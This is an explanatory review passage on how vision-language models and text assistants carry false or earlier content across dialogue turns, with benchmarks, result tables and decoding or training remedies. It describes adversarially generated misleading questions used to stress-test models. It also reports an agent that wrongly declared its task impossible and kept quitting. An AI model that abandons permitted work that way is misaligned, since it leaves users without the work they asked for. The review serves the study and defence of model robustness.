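*Mitigating Dialogue Hallucination for Large Vision Language Models via Adversarial Instruction Tuning* (Park, Qian and colleagues, 2024) introduced EvalDial, which adds earlier exchanges to questions from existing datasets. EvalDial supplies only the earlier questions and the tested model writes the answers, so the history can mislead the model even when it is true.

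EvalDial uses general questions that suit any image, random questions unrelated to the image, and adversarial questions that are about the image but tend to cause mistakes. To find adversarial questions, a program adds random noise to the numerical form of another model's prompt, has that model write a question, and keeps the noise if the tested model's final answer moves further from the correct one. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4 to write misleading questions, LLaVA's performance did not clearly fall.

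After an adversarial exchange, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on three sets of image questions fell by an average of 13.1% of its original value. It fell by 2.5% after general exchanges and 1.7% after random ones. In one example, an earlier turn contained the word "red", and the model then gave red as the colour of a person's hair.

VisDiaHalBench, also from 2024, has 5,000 dialogues of five turns. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues note in *MM-Snowball* (2026) that its creators used edited photographs. In their tests, Li and colleagues give the model the original photograph and ask it the last question. The false turns probably arise because an answer that is correct for an edited photograph can be false for the original. A wrong history in VisDiaHalBench can mix false answers with true ones, whereas MMHalSnowball builds each history around a single false statement.

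Jiang and colleagues built their own benchmark, also called MM-Snowball, from 4,992 six-turn dialogues. A language model lists the objects, attributes and relations in an image, and the researchers change one of them, for example by turning a cheetah into a leopard. Later questions build on the change.

| Turn | The user asks |
|---|---|
| 1 | What the image shows, or how many of something |
| 2 | About details such as colour and position |
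| 3 | A question that assumes the false item, such as why a non-existent animal is running |
| 4 | A question that calls the false item "it" or "they" |
| 5 | For a conclusion based on the false item |
| 6 | The model to look closely at the image again |

### Newer models do not always resist better

The table gives accuracy on VisDiaHalBench, as measured by Li and colleagues.

| Model | No history | Factual history | Wrong history |
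|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 77.16 | 86.38 | 30.72 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 75.58 | 87.66 | 36.38 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.52 | 79.20 | 65.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.86 | 88.44 | 54.62 |

Qwen3-VL is newer than Qwen2.5-VL and more accurate without a dialogue history, but a wrong history lowers its accuracy by 26 points, compared with 8 for Qwen2.5-VL. Qwen3-VL also gains slightly more from a factual history. The newer model seems to use earlier turns more, whether or not they are right.

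Larger and commercial models vary just as much on MM-Snowball. GPT-5 graded all the answers, including its own, and its grades correlated well with those of three human experts.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 | Turns 3 to 5 all correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.35 | 1.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 33.10 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.65 | 51.45 | 13.85 | 5.05 | 72.05 | 1.15 |
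| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.25 | 50.95 | 24.25 | 10.60 | 74.40 | 3.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 55.75 | 43.05 | 24.55 | 17.55 | 72.15 | 4.60 |
| GPT-5 | 67.95 | 46.70 | 51.85 | 49.35 | 77.80 | 23.25 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.05 | 61.25 | 59.45 | 65.15 | 76.35 | 36.95 |
| Seed-1.6 | 65.60 | 69.25 | 63.95 | 62.55 | 78.25 | 41.70 |

Kimi K2.5 and Seed-1.6 were about as accurate at turn 5 as at turn 1, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell by more than four-fifths. Even Seed-1.6 got all three misleading turns right in only 42% of dialogues. Developers have since replaced several of these models, so the results probably understate what the best current models can do.

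Each turn in the benchmark asks a different question, a weakness that the three-history design avoids. Accuracy at turn 2, for instance, was between 21.50% and 42.20% for every model. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that even a short history interferes with the use of the image, but questions about fine details may also be harder. Asking every question without the earlier turns would separate the two effects.

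### Copying, trust or consistency

A model could repeat a false earlier answer for several reasons. It may copy words from the dialogue history regardless of what they refer to. It may use the earlier answer as evidence about the image. It may also favour continuations that agree with its own earlier replies, and text-only models are known to stick to their earlier errors. Only the first is strictly a copying shortcut, because a false statement about a person's trousers still addresses a question about those trousers.

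MMHalSnowball can't separate these explanations because every false statement in it bears directly on the question. Zhong and colleagues deliberately left out changes that would not affect the answer, such as calling a bike blue when the question is about trousers. Those cases would be a good test of copying. If the model then called the trousers blue, neither trust nor consistency could explain the error, because nothing in the history had described the trousers as blue.

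Other edits to the history would separate trust from consistency. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Edit to the history | Copying | Trust | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attach the false word to another object | Error remains | Error disappears | Error disappears |
| Move the false statement from the model's reply to the user's message | Error remains | Depends on how reliable the model takes the user to be | Error becomes rarer |
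| Add that the speaker could not see the image | Error remains | Error becomes rarer | Error remains |

None of the four benchmarks compares these edits, but in both EvalDial and MMHalSnowball, unrelated earlier turns did little harm to LLaVA, so it doesn't copy earlier text indiscriminately. This is limited evidence against copying, because random turns rarely contain a word that would fit the current question. Copying explains the hair example better if "red" described something else in the image.

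The turn 5 question in MM-Snowball asks for a conclusion that follows from the false item, so a model often can't make the expected kind of mistake just by repeating earlier words. Most models did even worse at turn 5 than at turn 4, which suggests that they had accepted the false item as fact and were reasoning from it. However, the turn 5 question also repeats the false item.

The recovery at turn 6 shows that the models still had access to the image. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the false history suppresses visual information without erasing it, and they attribute this to a preference for consistency. But a request to look closely again also suggests that something was wrong, so the result could also be explained by a tendency to trust the user. On MMHalSnowball, however, a plain instruction to answer "based on the given image" lowered LLaVA's accuracy from 14.96% to 13.41%.

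A model may also notice an error without mentioning it. In *FPCO-Dialog*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models from the Gemini, GPT, Qwen, InternVL and LLaVA families on conversations in which the user makes the mistake. The first three of ten questions describe an object correctly, and the other seven repeat the same false description, such as calling a train a bus. On average, the models corrected about 56% of false identities, 41% of false attributes and 15% of false locations. They wrongly corrected only about 1% of the accurate descriptions.

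Ma and colleagues don't count a missing correction as an error, because a helpful person might also answer a question about "the bus" without quibbling. They also don't call it deference to the user, since the model may not have noticed the mistake. It probably didn't notice many of the location errors. Asking the model in a new conversation where the object is would show whether it could have noticed. The same check would help interpret any result on wrong histories, and the no-history condition already provides it for MMHalSnowball and VisDiaHalBench.

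### Training on misleading conversations

An early remedy was to train models on dialogue histories that cause mistakes. Park and colleagues inserted EvalDial-style exchanges into the conversations used to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5, a method they called adversarial instruction tuning. These exchanges provide examples where copying fails, which ordinary dialogue data may lack.

The model received the misleading exchanges as input, but the training loss excluded the answers in them. Otherwise, training would have rewarded the model for writing those answers. On IconQA, a set of questions about diagrams, accuracy after an adversarial exchange was 47.8% with the exclusion and 29.8% without it.

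After tuning, the adversarial exchanges lowered the model's accuracy on image questions by 5.4% instead of 13.1%, and its score on image captions by 1.4% instead of 21.0%. Some of the benefit may come from familiarity, because the training data included examples from most of the datasets in the test. The caption score on NoCaps, one of those datasets, rose from 42.1 to 53.3 even without any earlier dialogue. WHOOPS, a set of strange images, gives better evidence because it was not in the listed training data. An adversarial exchange lowered the tuned model's score on it from 42.8 to 42.2, and the original model's from 39.7 to 34.8.

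Park and colleagues also measured how strongly small changes to the dialogue and image tokens would affect the probability of the answer. In the original LLaVA, the dialogue accounted for 37% of the total influence when the answer was wrong and 19% when it was right. After tuning, its share for wrong answers fell to 25%. The measure is correlational, but it agrees with the accuracy results. Park and colleagues did not test whether the tuned model still makes full use of the dialogue when the earlier answers are correct.

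### Comparing predictions with and without the image

Other remedies leave the model as it is and change how it picks each word. Contrastive decoding compares two predictions and favours words that the image makes more likely. It resembles the subtraction that Niu and colleagues used for single questions, but it works on every token of a sentence. Favero, Zancato and colleagues, in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, call their version M3ID. The score of each possible next token is

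$$\ln p_{\text{image}} + \frac{1-\gamma_t}{\gamma_t}\left(\ln p_{\text{image}} - \ln p_{\text{text}}\right), \qquad \gamma_t = e^{-\lambda t}$$

where *p*<sub>image</sub> is the token's probability with the image and *p*<sub>text</sub> its probability without it. The number *t* counts the tokens written so far, and *λ* sets how quickly the correction grows. It grows because the image has less influence on each new token as the text gets longer, and Favero and colleagues found more non-existent objects towards the end of LLaVA's descriptions.

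In the paper's example, a model describing a kitchen with an oven is about to name another object. Kitchens usually have a fridge, but this photograph shows a toaster. The table uses invented probabilities and γ = 0.5, so the fraction in the formula equals 1.

| Next word | With the image | Text only | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| fridge | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| toaster | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
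| silver | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.01 |

The model outputs "toaster" because the image made it eight times as likely. In tests on a LLaVA model with 13 billion parameters, M3ID reduced the share of non-existent objects in image descriptions by 25%.

M3ID barely helps when earlier answers in the dialogue are wrong. Li and colleagues found that it raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on MMHalSnowball only from 14.72% to 15.02%. VCD, a related method that compares the original image with a distorted copy, reached 17.60%.

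The formula suggests two reasons. First, answers in MMHalSnowball are meant to be a word or short phrase, and the correction is close to zero at the start of an answer, so they receive little correction. Second, a strong false statement can dominate the predictions made both with and without the image. Suppose the history says that black trousers are blue. If "blue" has a probability of 0.90 with the image and 0.95 without it, and "black" has the remaining probability in each case, even a correction at γ = 0.5 leaves "blue" at 0.81.

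### Mixing in a prediction without the history

Zhong and colleagues instead compute a prediction from the image and the current question alone, then mix it with the ordinary one. Their method, residual visual decoding, combines the scores that the model assigns to tokens before turning them into probabilities:

$$z = \alpha\,z_{\text{no history}} + (1-\alpha)\,z_{\text{history}}, \qquad \alpha = \min(2\tau,\,1)$$

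τ measures how much the image changes the model's prediction when the model has no history. It is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predictions with and without the image, which is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they have no words in common. When τ is high, the question is probably about something visible, so the method gives more weight to the prediction without the history. The history keeps its influence when τ is low, because the answer may depend on it.

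In the trousers example, suppose "blue" has a probability of 0.9 with the history and "black" has a probability of 0.9 without it. With α = 0.6, the mixture gives "black" a probability of about 0.61.

To check that the method didn't discard the history, the researchers inserted a sentence saying that someone with a random six-digit number had provided the image, then asked who provided it. LLaVA answered correctly 92.84% of the time with ordinary decoding and 91.54% with the new method. This is an easy case, because the question has nothing to do with the image. A question like "What color is it?" is harder, because without the history the model may confidently give the color of the wrong object, and the image would still make τ large.

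Li and colleagues found that residual visual decoding raised LLaVA's accuracy on MMHalSnowball from 14.72% to 32.62% when the dialogue history was wrong, but lowered it from 88.74% to 83.87% when the history was factual. The other two models they ran on that benchmark also lost about 5 or 6 percentage points with a factual history.

On MM-Snowball, the same method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy at turn 5 from 3.15% to only 3.30%. Jiang and colleagues added a second step and called the combination Conflict-Aware Visual Rectification. While the model computes a token, this step checks the prediction's uncertainty in the intermediate layers and mixes image information back in when the uncertainty is high. The combination reached 3.50% at turn 5, which is seven more correct answers across 2,000 test dialogues than with no remedy. At turn 6, accuracy rose from 46.90% to 47.85%.

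Jiang and colleagues describe this as a significantly flatter decline, but the figures don't support that. Removing the history probably helps so little because of how the questions are written. At turn 4, the model needs the history to know what "it" refers to, and at turn 5, the false item is in the question itself, so removing the history doesn't remove it.

### Checking earlier answers against the image

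Support-Guided Triadic Decoding, a four-step method from Li and colleagues, tries to find the false answers so that it can leave the rest of the history alone.

**Score the earlier answers.** The method rewrites each earlier question so that it makes sense by itself, then lists other possible answers of the same type. For a yes-or-no question, that is the opposite answer. For colours, counts and positions, the alternatives come from a fixed list. BLIP, a separate image model, rates how likely each answer is. If ℓ(*u*) is the log-likelihood of the earlier answer and ℓ(*u*<sub>m</sub>) that of alternative *m*, the support for the earlier answer is

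$$s = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(\ell(u) - \ell(u_m)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The method treats an answer as unreliable if *s* is 0.5 or less. Suppose the history describes a green car as red, and BLIP gives "red" −3, "green" −1 and "blue" −4. The support for "red" is then (0.12 + 0.73)/2, or about 0.43, so the method catches the error. But averaging can let a false answer pass if it is the second most plausible on a long list. If the list also includes yellow and purple at −6 each, the support for "red" rises to 0.69 and the method misses the error. Comparing the answer only with the best alternative would avoid this.

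The method reduces attention to an unreliable answer by subtracting 4 from the attention scores that later tokens give to its words. This divides their weight by about 55 relative to the other words. The subtraction applies in every layer and to all later text, so it also limits the answer's indirect influence through the words in between. The rest of the dialogue keeps its normal influence.

For each new token, the dialogue model computes three sets of scores: one with the full history (*z*), one with reduced attention (*z*<sub>ref</sub>) and one without any earlier answers (*z*<sub>vis</sub>). The third set still uses the earlier questions, along with a version of the image that fades out everything except one region. Another BLIP model chooses that region from five candidates by finding the best match for the current question.

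**Combine them.** With the settings in the paper, the final score is

$$\tilde z = z_{\text{ref}} + 0.75\,z_{\text{vis}} + 3.5\,(z_{\text{ref}} - z)$$

The difference in brackets is the effect of reducing attention to the suspect answer. Words that depended on that answer lose score, and words that it had made less likely gain score. For example, if "red" scores 4 with the full history, 3 with reduced attention and 1 without earlier answers, and "green" scores 2, 3 and 3, the words tie under reduced attention, but their combined scores are 0.25 for "red" and 8.75 for "green". A filter also removes words that are too improbable under reduced attention, and it is stricter when the predictions agree and the history looks reliable.

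### Large gains under a wrong history

The table compares the methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Method | MMHalSnowball: none | Factual | Wrong | VisDiaHalBench: none | Factual | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 71.00 | 88.74 | 14.72 | 77.16 | 86.38 | 30.72 |
| VCD | 70.02 | 88.84 | 17.60 | 77.60 | 86.80 | 32.04 |
| M3ID | 72.37 | 90.27 | 15.02 | 79.10 | 87.32 | 30.74 |
| Residual visual decoding | 71.00 | 83.87 | 32.62 | 77.16 | 87.20 | 43.36 |
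| Support-guided decoding | 77.30 | 91.17 | 48.34 | 83.06 | 91.28 | 83.04 |

With support-guided decoding, a wrong history does no measurable harm to LLaVA on VisDiaHalBench, but still lowers its score on MMHalSnowball by 29 points. Li and colleagues suggest that VisDiaHalBench's longer dialogues also contain true and useful turns, which can still help once the method has weakened the false ones. The method adds about 6 points even without a history, so better use of the image region accounts for part of the gain, though clearly not most of it.

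The method also helps newer models. On VisDiaHalBench with a wrong dialogue history, it raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 54.62% to 80.66% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 65.20% to 78.00%. With a factual history, Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell by 1.3 points and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's stayed the same.

Li and colleagues removed or changed parts of the method to find out which ones mattered, again with LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Version | MMHalSnowball: factual | Wrong | VisDiaHalBench: factual | Wrong |
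|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 91.17 | 48.34 | 91.28 | 83.04 |
| Reduced attention to every checkable answer | 79.25 | 51.23 | 89.66 | 82.77 |
| No prediction with reduced attention | 91.74 | 24.39 | 90.86 | 61.38 |
| No prediction without earlier answers | 88.08 | 39.05 | 85.60 | 72.66 |
| No prediction with the full history | 91.19 | 45.59 | 91.68 | 81.60 |
| No filter | 88.78 | 49.24 | 90.80 | 82.36 |

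Reducing attention to the suspect words has the largest effect. This is good causal evidence that false answers influence the new answer through attention to those words, although it doesn't show whether the model copies them or treats them as true. Weakening attention to every checkable answer works slightly better against false statements on MMHalSnowball but lowers the score by 12 points when the history is true, so selecting only the suspect words protects useful history.

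A simpler option is to delete the suspect answers. With a wrong history, deletion scored only 1.63 points below the complete method on MMHalSnowball but 12.70 points below it on VisDiaHalBench. Li and colleagues explain that deleting an answer also removes its reliable details, which later turns may need. The small gap on MMHalSnowball suggests that finding the false answer matters far more there than how the method weakens it.

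### A second model and a list of alternatives

Each new token requires three runs of the dialogue model instead of one. Residual visual decoding also needs three predictions, so the extra computation compared with that method comes mainly from the two BLIP models. One scores every checkable earlier answer and its alternatives, which only has to be done once, and the other compares five versions of the image with the current question.

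The reliance on BLIP is a larger limitation. If BLIP is wrong about the image, the method can weaken a true answer or keep a false one. BLIP may also account for much of the method's performance on MMHalSnowball, where the false statement concerns the same fact as the final question, so checking the statement is nearly the same task as answering the question. Testing BLIP alone on the final questions would show how much the dialogue model adds.

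The method also works only on answers with clear alternatives, so it leaves alone ambiguous turns, unanswerable turns, and any answer for which it can't build a list of alternatives. The model can therefore still copy Ana's name in the earlier example, where BLIP could not check the name against the video. But a false answer to "What is she doing?" may also lack a fixed list of alternatives, and it would then stay in the history and keep its full influence on later answers.

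## Text assistants that repeat earlier turns and the prompt

Text assistants carry their mistakes into later turns, much as image models do when the dialogue history contains wrong answers. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, they did worse when a user revealed a task over several messages than when the user stated it all at once, and removing their earlier replies recovered part of the lost performance. Models that reason in writing before they answer also copy long passages of the prompt into that reasoning. Training that only penalised this copying did worse than ordinary training for accuracy, but training that also rewarded the use of relevant text did better.

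### The same task in one message or several

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split each of 600 instructions into pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, such as writing code, querying a database and solving arithmetic problems. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. One problem asks how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he can build 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. The first piece asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight.

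Across 15 models, scores fell by an average of 39% of their original value. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score dropped from 97.4% to 68.1% on code and from 97.8% to 36.3% on calling software functions. The splitting itself lost little information, since the models kept 95.1% of their original scores when they received all the pieces as a list in one message.

The researchers ran each instruction ten times. The score in a good run (the 90th percentile) fell by 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs (the 90th and 10th percentiles) more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but their results varied much more from one conversation to the next.

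Laban and Hayashi suggest four causes. Models answer too early, rely too much on their earlier wrong attempts, give too much weight to the first and last messages, and write long replies that add assumptions. Relying on earlier attempts is the closest to copying. If a model answers the snowball question before it learns about the melting, it will probably say 3 hours. The right answer is 5 hours, because melting leaves a net gain of only 12 snowballs an hour. A model that starts from its old answer might work out that 24 snowballs melt in 3 hours, add 1.2 hours to replace them, and say 4.2. This mistake comes from the earlier reply, even though the new answer doesn't repeat an earlier number.

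Two further versions of the test repeated what the user had already said. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks.

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One new piece per message, plus all earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then a final message with all of them | 66.5 | 76.6 |

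In the last row, the final message contains everything in the single message of the second row, yet GPT-4o scored 14.3 points lower and GPT-4o-mini 17.9 points lower. This happened even though the models had extra chances, since a correct answer at any point in the conversation counted. The earlier conversation therefore seems to have lowered the scores in a way that a full reminder could not correct. This comparison can't show whether the user's incomplete messages or the model's own replies were responsible.

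### Newer measurements

Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, used the same design with ten models, including OpenAI's 5.6 Luna and Google's Gemma-4-31B. Their questions require facts from several documents, and a search system fetched documents before each reply. The average score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, fell 11.7%, from 43.6 to 38.5. Luna's score fell by 5.4 points and Gemma's by only 0.7.

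Most of this loss came from the new wording, not from the conversation. Putting all the pieces in one message already lowered the average by 5.8 points, because the search systems worked less well with that wording. Spreading the pieces over several messages then recovered 0.6 points, since later searches found documents that the first had missed. But when the search found every necessary document for both versions of a question, the version with several messages still scored 11.6 points lower, so some difficulty in combining information across turns remains even when the search works.

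The 39% and 11.7% figures come from different tasks, and some of the models are the same, so the fall doesn't show that models have improved by that much.

Other recent tests compare a first request with later, different requests. This design is weaker because the later requests may be harder. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on first requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. GPT-5.4-mini lost only 2.1 points, but it started much lower, at 57.6%. According to the paper, the model grading the replies did not receive the tool results from earlier requests. An agent that correctly reused an earlier result could therefore have lost points for useful copying. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 to 59.0 after the first question.

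Models can also keep too little of what they wrote before. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six mostly older models on programs that a user kept changing. In 40% to 73% of the tasks, the models broke something that had worked earlier in the eight turns. Teaching a model to rely less on its earlier replies could easily make this worse.

### Taking the earlier replies away

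*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) studied real conversations with assistants. In one, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for simplifying complex data, and later asked the model to use t-SNE, another such method, instead. The model wrote the new code but copied a distance setting from the UMAP version that was inappropriate for t-SNE, which introduced a bug. When the researchers removed the model's previous reply, it wrote correct code.

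Huang and colleagues then had Claude Haiku 4.5 look for similar problems in 729 replies by GPT-5.2. It flagged 14.3% of them, most often because the reply continued with earlier content or style despite a new instruction. For the three most common types of problem, the researchers replaced all the earlier assistant replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. Haiku flagged none of the 96 new replies. They conclude that the content of the earlier replies caused the problems, rather than the length of the conversation.

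This result is weaker than it looks because, with the original replies removed, there was nothing to carry over, so a judge looking for carry-over could hardly find any. The researchers also don't report how many of the 96 problems would have recurred if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the original history.

Their arithmetic test avoids the first problem because it counts correct answers. They used Laban's split problems and replaced each earlier assistant reply with a short placeholder, but kept the user's messages. Accuracy partly recovered, so some of the harm in these conversations came from the model's own replies. The reminder experiment couldn't establish this.

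In the real conversations, one-sentence summaries of the earlier replies often worked as well as the full text or better, as judged by GPT-5. Removing the replies lowered quality modestly, and also removing the user's earlier messages lowered it a lot. About 36% of later user messages needed no earlier turn. These results agree with the experiment described earlier that replaced replies with "Acknowledged", where large benefits and large losses mostly cancelled out.

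### Answers that resemble the previous reply

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines contextual inertia as a model's tendency to stick to earlier reasoning that new information has made wrong. In the paper's example, a user in a hurry changes the budget for a trip. The model keeps its plan of hailing a ride and suggests looking for a carpool, which the user doesn't have time to do.

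To measure inertia, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the resemblance between the reasoning in a final answer and the previous reply as weak, moderate or strong. They compared conversation histories that led to a correct final answer with those that led to a wrong one. Resemblance was mostly strong in both groups, and the ratings had nearly the same distribution. They conclude that models keep their earlier reasoning indiscriminately.

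The comparison can't fully support this, because it sorts histories by the final answer rather than by whether the previous reply was right. If a model corrected nine out of ten wrong replies, those nine conversations would count as good histories, and only the tenth, where it repeated its mistake, would count as bad. The bad group would then show a strong resemblance between the previous reply and the final answer, even though the model usually corrected itself. Sorting by whether the previous reply was right would show how often a model keeps a wrong one.

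Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4o find the source of each wrong final answer. It attributed 70% to 90% of the errors to earlier replies, which had either contained the mistake or misled the model in some other way. The remaining errors were new mistakes in the last turn.

These percentages apply only to problems the model could usually solve, because the researchers kept only conversations where it got more than 70% of answers right when given all the information in one message. This is a sensible way to study the effect of the conversation, but it leaves out harder problems, where new mistakes in the last turn are more likely. GPT-4o also only read the conversations, and nobody corrected the earlier reply to check whether the final answer would change.

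### Training toward the single-message answer

The remedy uses the model's better answers to complete questions as a guide, or "anchor", for its answers in conversation. It has four steps:

1. Split school mathematics problems from GSM8K into several messages, and collect the model's replies to them.
2. Keep the histories where the model would do better with all the user's information in one message.
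3. For each history, sample a group of *G* final replies and give each one a reward.
4. Make replies with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The reward for a reply of *n* tokens is

$$R = R_v + \alpha R_s, \qquad R_s = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_0(m_t \mid i_{\text{full}},\, m_{<t})\right)^{1/n}$$

*R*<sub>v</sub> is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. *R*<sub>s</sub> is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the original model, π<sub>0</sub>, would give the reply's tokens *m*<sub>t</sub> if it had received all the user's information, *i*<sub>full</sub>, in one message. A three-token reply with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 has an *R*<sub>s</sub> of about 0.87. If the last token is instead a number left over from an early guess and has a probability of 0.1, *R*<sub>s</sub> drops to about 0.42.

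Chen and colleagues set α to 1/*G* so that a correct reply always scores above average when any reply in the group is wrong. A correct reply's lead is smallest when only one reply is wrong. The average of *R*<sub>v</sub> is then 1 − 1/*G*, so a correct reply leads by only 1/*G*. Since *R*<sub>s</sub> lies between 0 and 1, the second term can never cancel that lead.

The table shows average accuracy on three tests. Two of them, one in mathematics and one in code, add information bit by bit. In the third, the user starts with wrong numbers in a mathematics problem and corrects them later.

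| Model | Before training | Reward for correctness only | With the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.9 | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.0 | 65.9 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.2 | 73.1 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.8 | 47.3 | 49.8 |

Rewarding correct answers in conversations alone produced 60% to 88% of the gain. The anchor added another 1.7 to 5.3 points. Its main practical advantage may be that it needs no answer key, since a version without the correctness reward did about as well. Accuracy on code also rose, although training used only mathematics.

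After training, final answers resembled the previous reply less when the history had led the original model to a wrong answer, and about as much as before in other cases. This pattern is consistent with selective copying. However, better accuracy alone would explain some of the drop, because a correct answer has to differ from a wrong previous reply.

The anchor merges only the user's messages, so it doesn't account for useful copying from the assistant's earlier replies. If the user writes "go with your second suggestion", the merged message doesn't contain the suggestion, and the original model would give a low probability to a reply that uses it. Chen and colleagues didn't test requests of this kind, but they did test summaries of long documents spread over several turns. Three of the four models improved on these, and Qwen2.5-7B stayed about the same.

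### Agents that imitate their own moves

In each round, an agent receives an observation, such as its position in a maze, and writes an action. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that agents did worse as their histories grew, well before the context window was full. When a model wrote a token, it attended unusually strongly to tokens near the same position in its earlier replies. Wan and colleagues call this pattern conversational inertia and consider it a sign that the agent imitates its earlier replies.

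The attention pattern alone doesn't prove that. Agents tend to write every reply in the same format, so matching positions often contain the same kind of word, such as the name of a move. A model could attend to those positions to avoid repeating a move it has already tried. Induction heads, the copying circuits described earlier, could also produce this pattern whether the copied word is right or wrong.

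Training later reduced this attention by about 11% in Qwen3-8B and raised the model's scores, but the direction of cause and effect is still unclear. A model that has learned to write more varied replies would also have fewer matching positions to attend to. Wan and colleagues call the pattern a plausible mechanism and don't claim to have shown that it causes the failures. Blocking attention to the matching positions would directly test whether it does.

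Their maze experiment is better evidence of imitation because it changes only the history. The agent always started from the same position with the same goal, but with one of two invented histories of four moves. The good history, "left, left, up, up", led straight to the current position, while the bad one, "right, left, right, left", just went back and forth. The agent then had up to 60 moves, and the researchers ran 64 attempts.

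Agents did far worse after the bad history. An agent that received only its latest six rounds scored only 3.1, even though the four bad moves soon dropped out of its input, probably because it had already made similar moves of its own by then. When the researchers instead cleared all but the latest round from time to time, the score was 32.8, because a single move can't show a back-and-forth pattern for the agent to imitate.

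### Clearing the history and preferring the shorter one

In the main experiments, the program let the history grow to 12 rounds, deleted all but the latest one, and let it grow again. This gave the agent about as much text on average as a fixed window of six rounds. It was also faster, because between deletions the model could reuse calculations for text it had already processed.

The second remedy, context preference learning, trains the model to choose moves as if it had a shorter history. At each step, the model proposes one move with a long history and one with only the latest six rounds. The program discards cases where the two moves are the same. Training then treats the short-history move, *a*<sub>s</sub>, as better than the long-history move, *a*<sub>l</sub>, with the loss

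$$L = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(a_s \mid c)}{\pi_0(a_s \mid c)} - \ln\frac{\pi(a_l \mid c)}{\pi_0(a_l \mid c)}\right]\right)$$

where *c* is the short history, π the model in training, π<sub>0</sub> the original model, σ the logistic function used earlier, and β a constant. The loss falls when *a*<sub>s</sub> gains more probability than *a*<sub>l</sub>, relative to the original model. Nobody checks which move was actually better, so the method needs no scores from the environment. The price is that it sometimes teaches the wrong lesson, when the long history contained something the agent needed.

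Wan and colleagues tested both remedies on eight tasks, including mazes, online shopping, household chores and Hangman. The table gives average scores. "Trained" means context preference learning, which the researchers could not apply to GPT-4o-mini.

| History the agent receives | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 54.4 | 59.0 | 48.3 | 47.9 | 64.6 |
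| Latest six rounds | 64.9 | 67.4 | 58.6 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| Summaries and recent rounds | 68.8 | 70.8 | 57.9 | 58.3 | 67.5 |
| Periodic clearing | 68.9 | 72.5 | 59.2 | 59.8 | 71.1 |

Clearing the history raised Qwen3-8B's score by 14.5 points, and training added another 3.6. For Llama-3.1-8B, training made almost no difference, and clearing was barely better than a fixed window. The claim that clearing works better because it interrupts imitation therefore has good support from Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini but very little from Llama-3.1-8B.

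Clearing the history also removes useful text. On some household tasks, the agent needed a record of the places it had already searched, and success was nearly impossible when the history was too short to cover the whole search. On other tasks, old text kept the agent stuck. In one case it concluded that the task was impossible and kept writing "exit" until the program next cleared the history. For web research, keeping the latest six rounds at each clearing gave 29.3% correct answers, compared with 25.0% for keeping none. How much history to keep evidently depends on how much later steps rely on earlier ones.

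### Copying the prompt into the reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its steps before it answers, and researchers call this text the reasoning trace. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, used the overlap rate defined earlier to compare the trace with the prompt. For a trace *y* of *m* tokens and runs of *n* tokens, it is

$$\text{Overlap}_n = \frac{1}{m-n+1} \sum_{i=1}^{m-n+1} \mathbf{1}\big[(y_i, \ldots, y_{i+n-1}) \text{ occurs in the prompt}\big]$$

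The bold **1** equals 1 if the run occurs in the prompt and 0 otherwise. A 12-token trace contains ten runs of three tokens. If five consecutive tokens come from the prompt and the rest are new, three of the ten runs match, so the overlap rate is 0.3. With runs of ten tokens, the rate is zero because only copied passages of at least ten tokens count.

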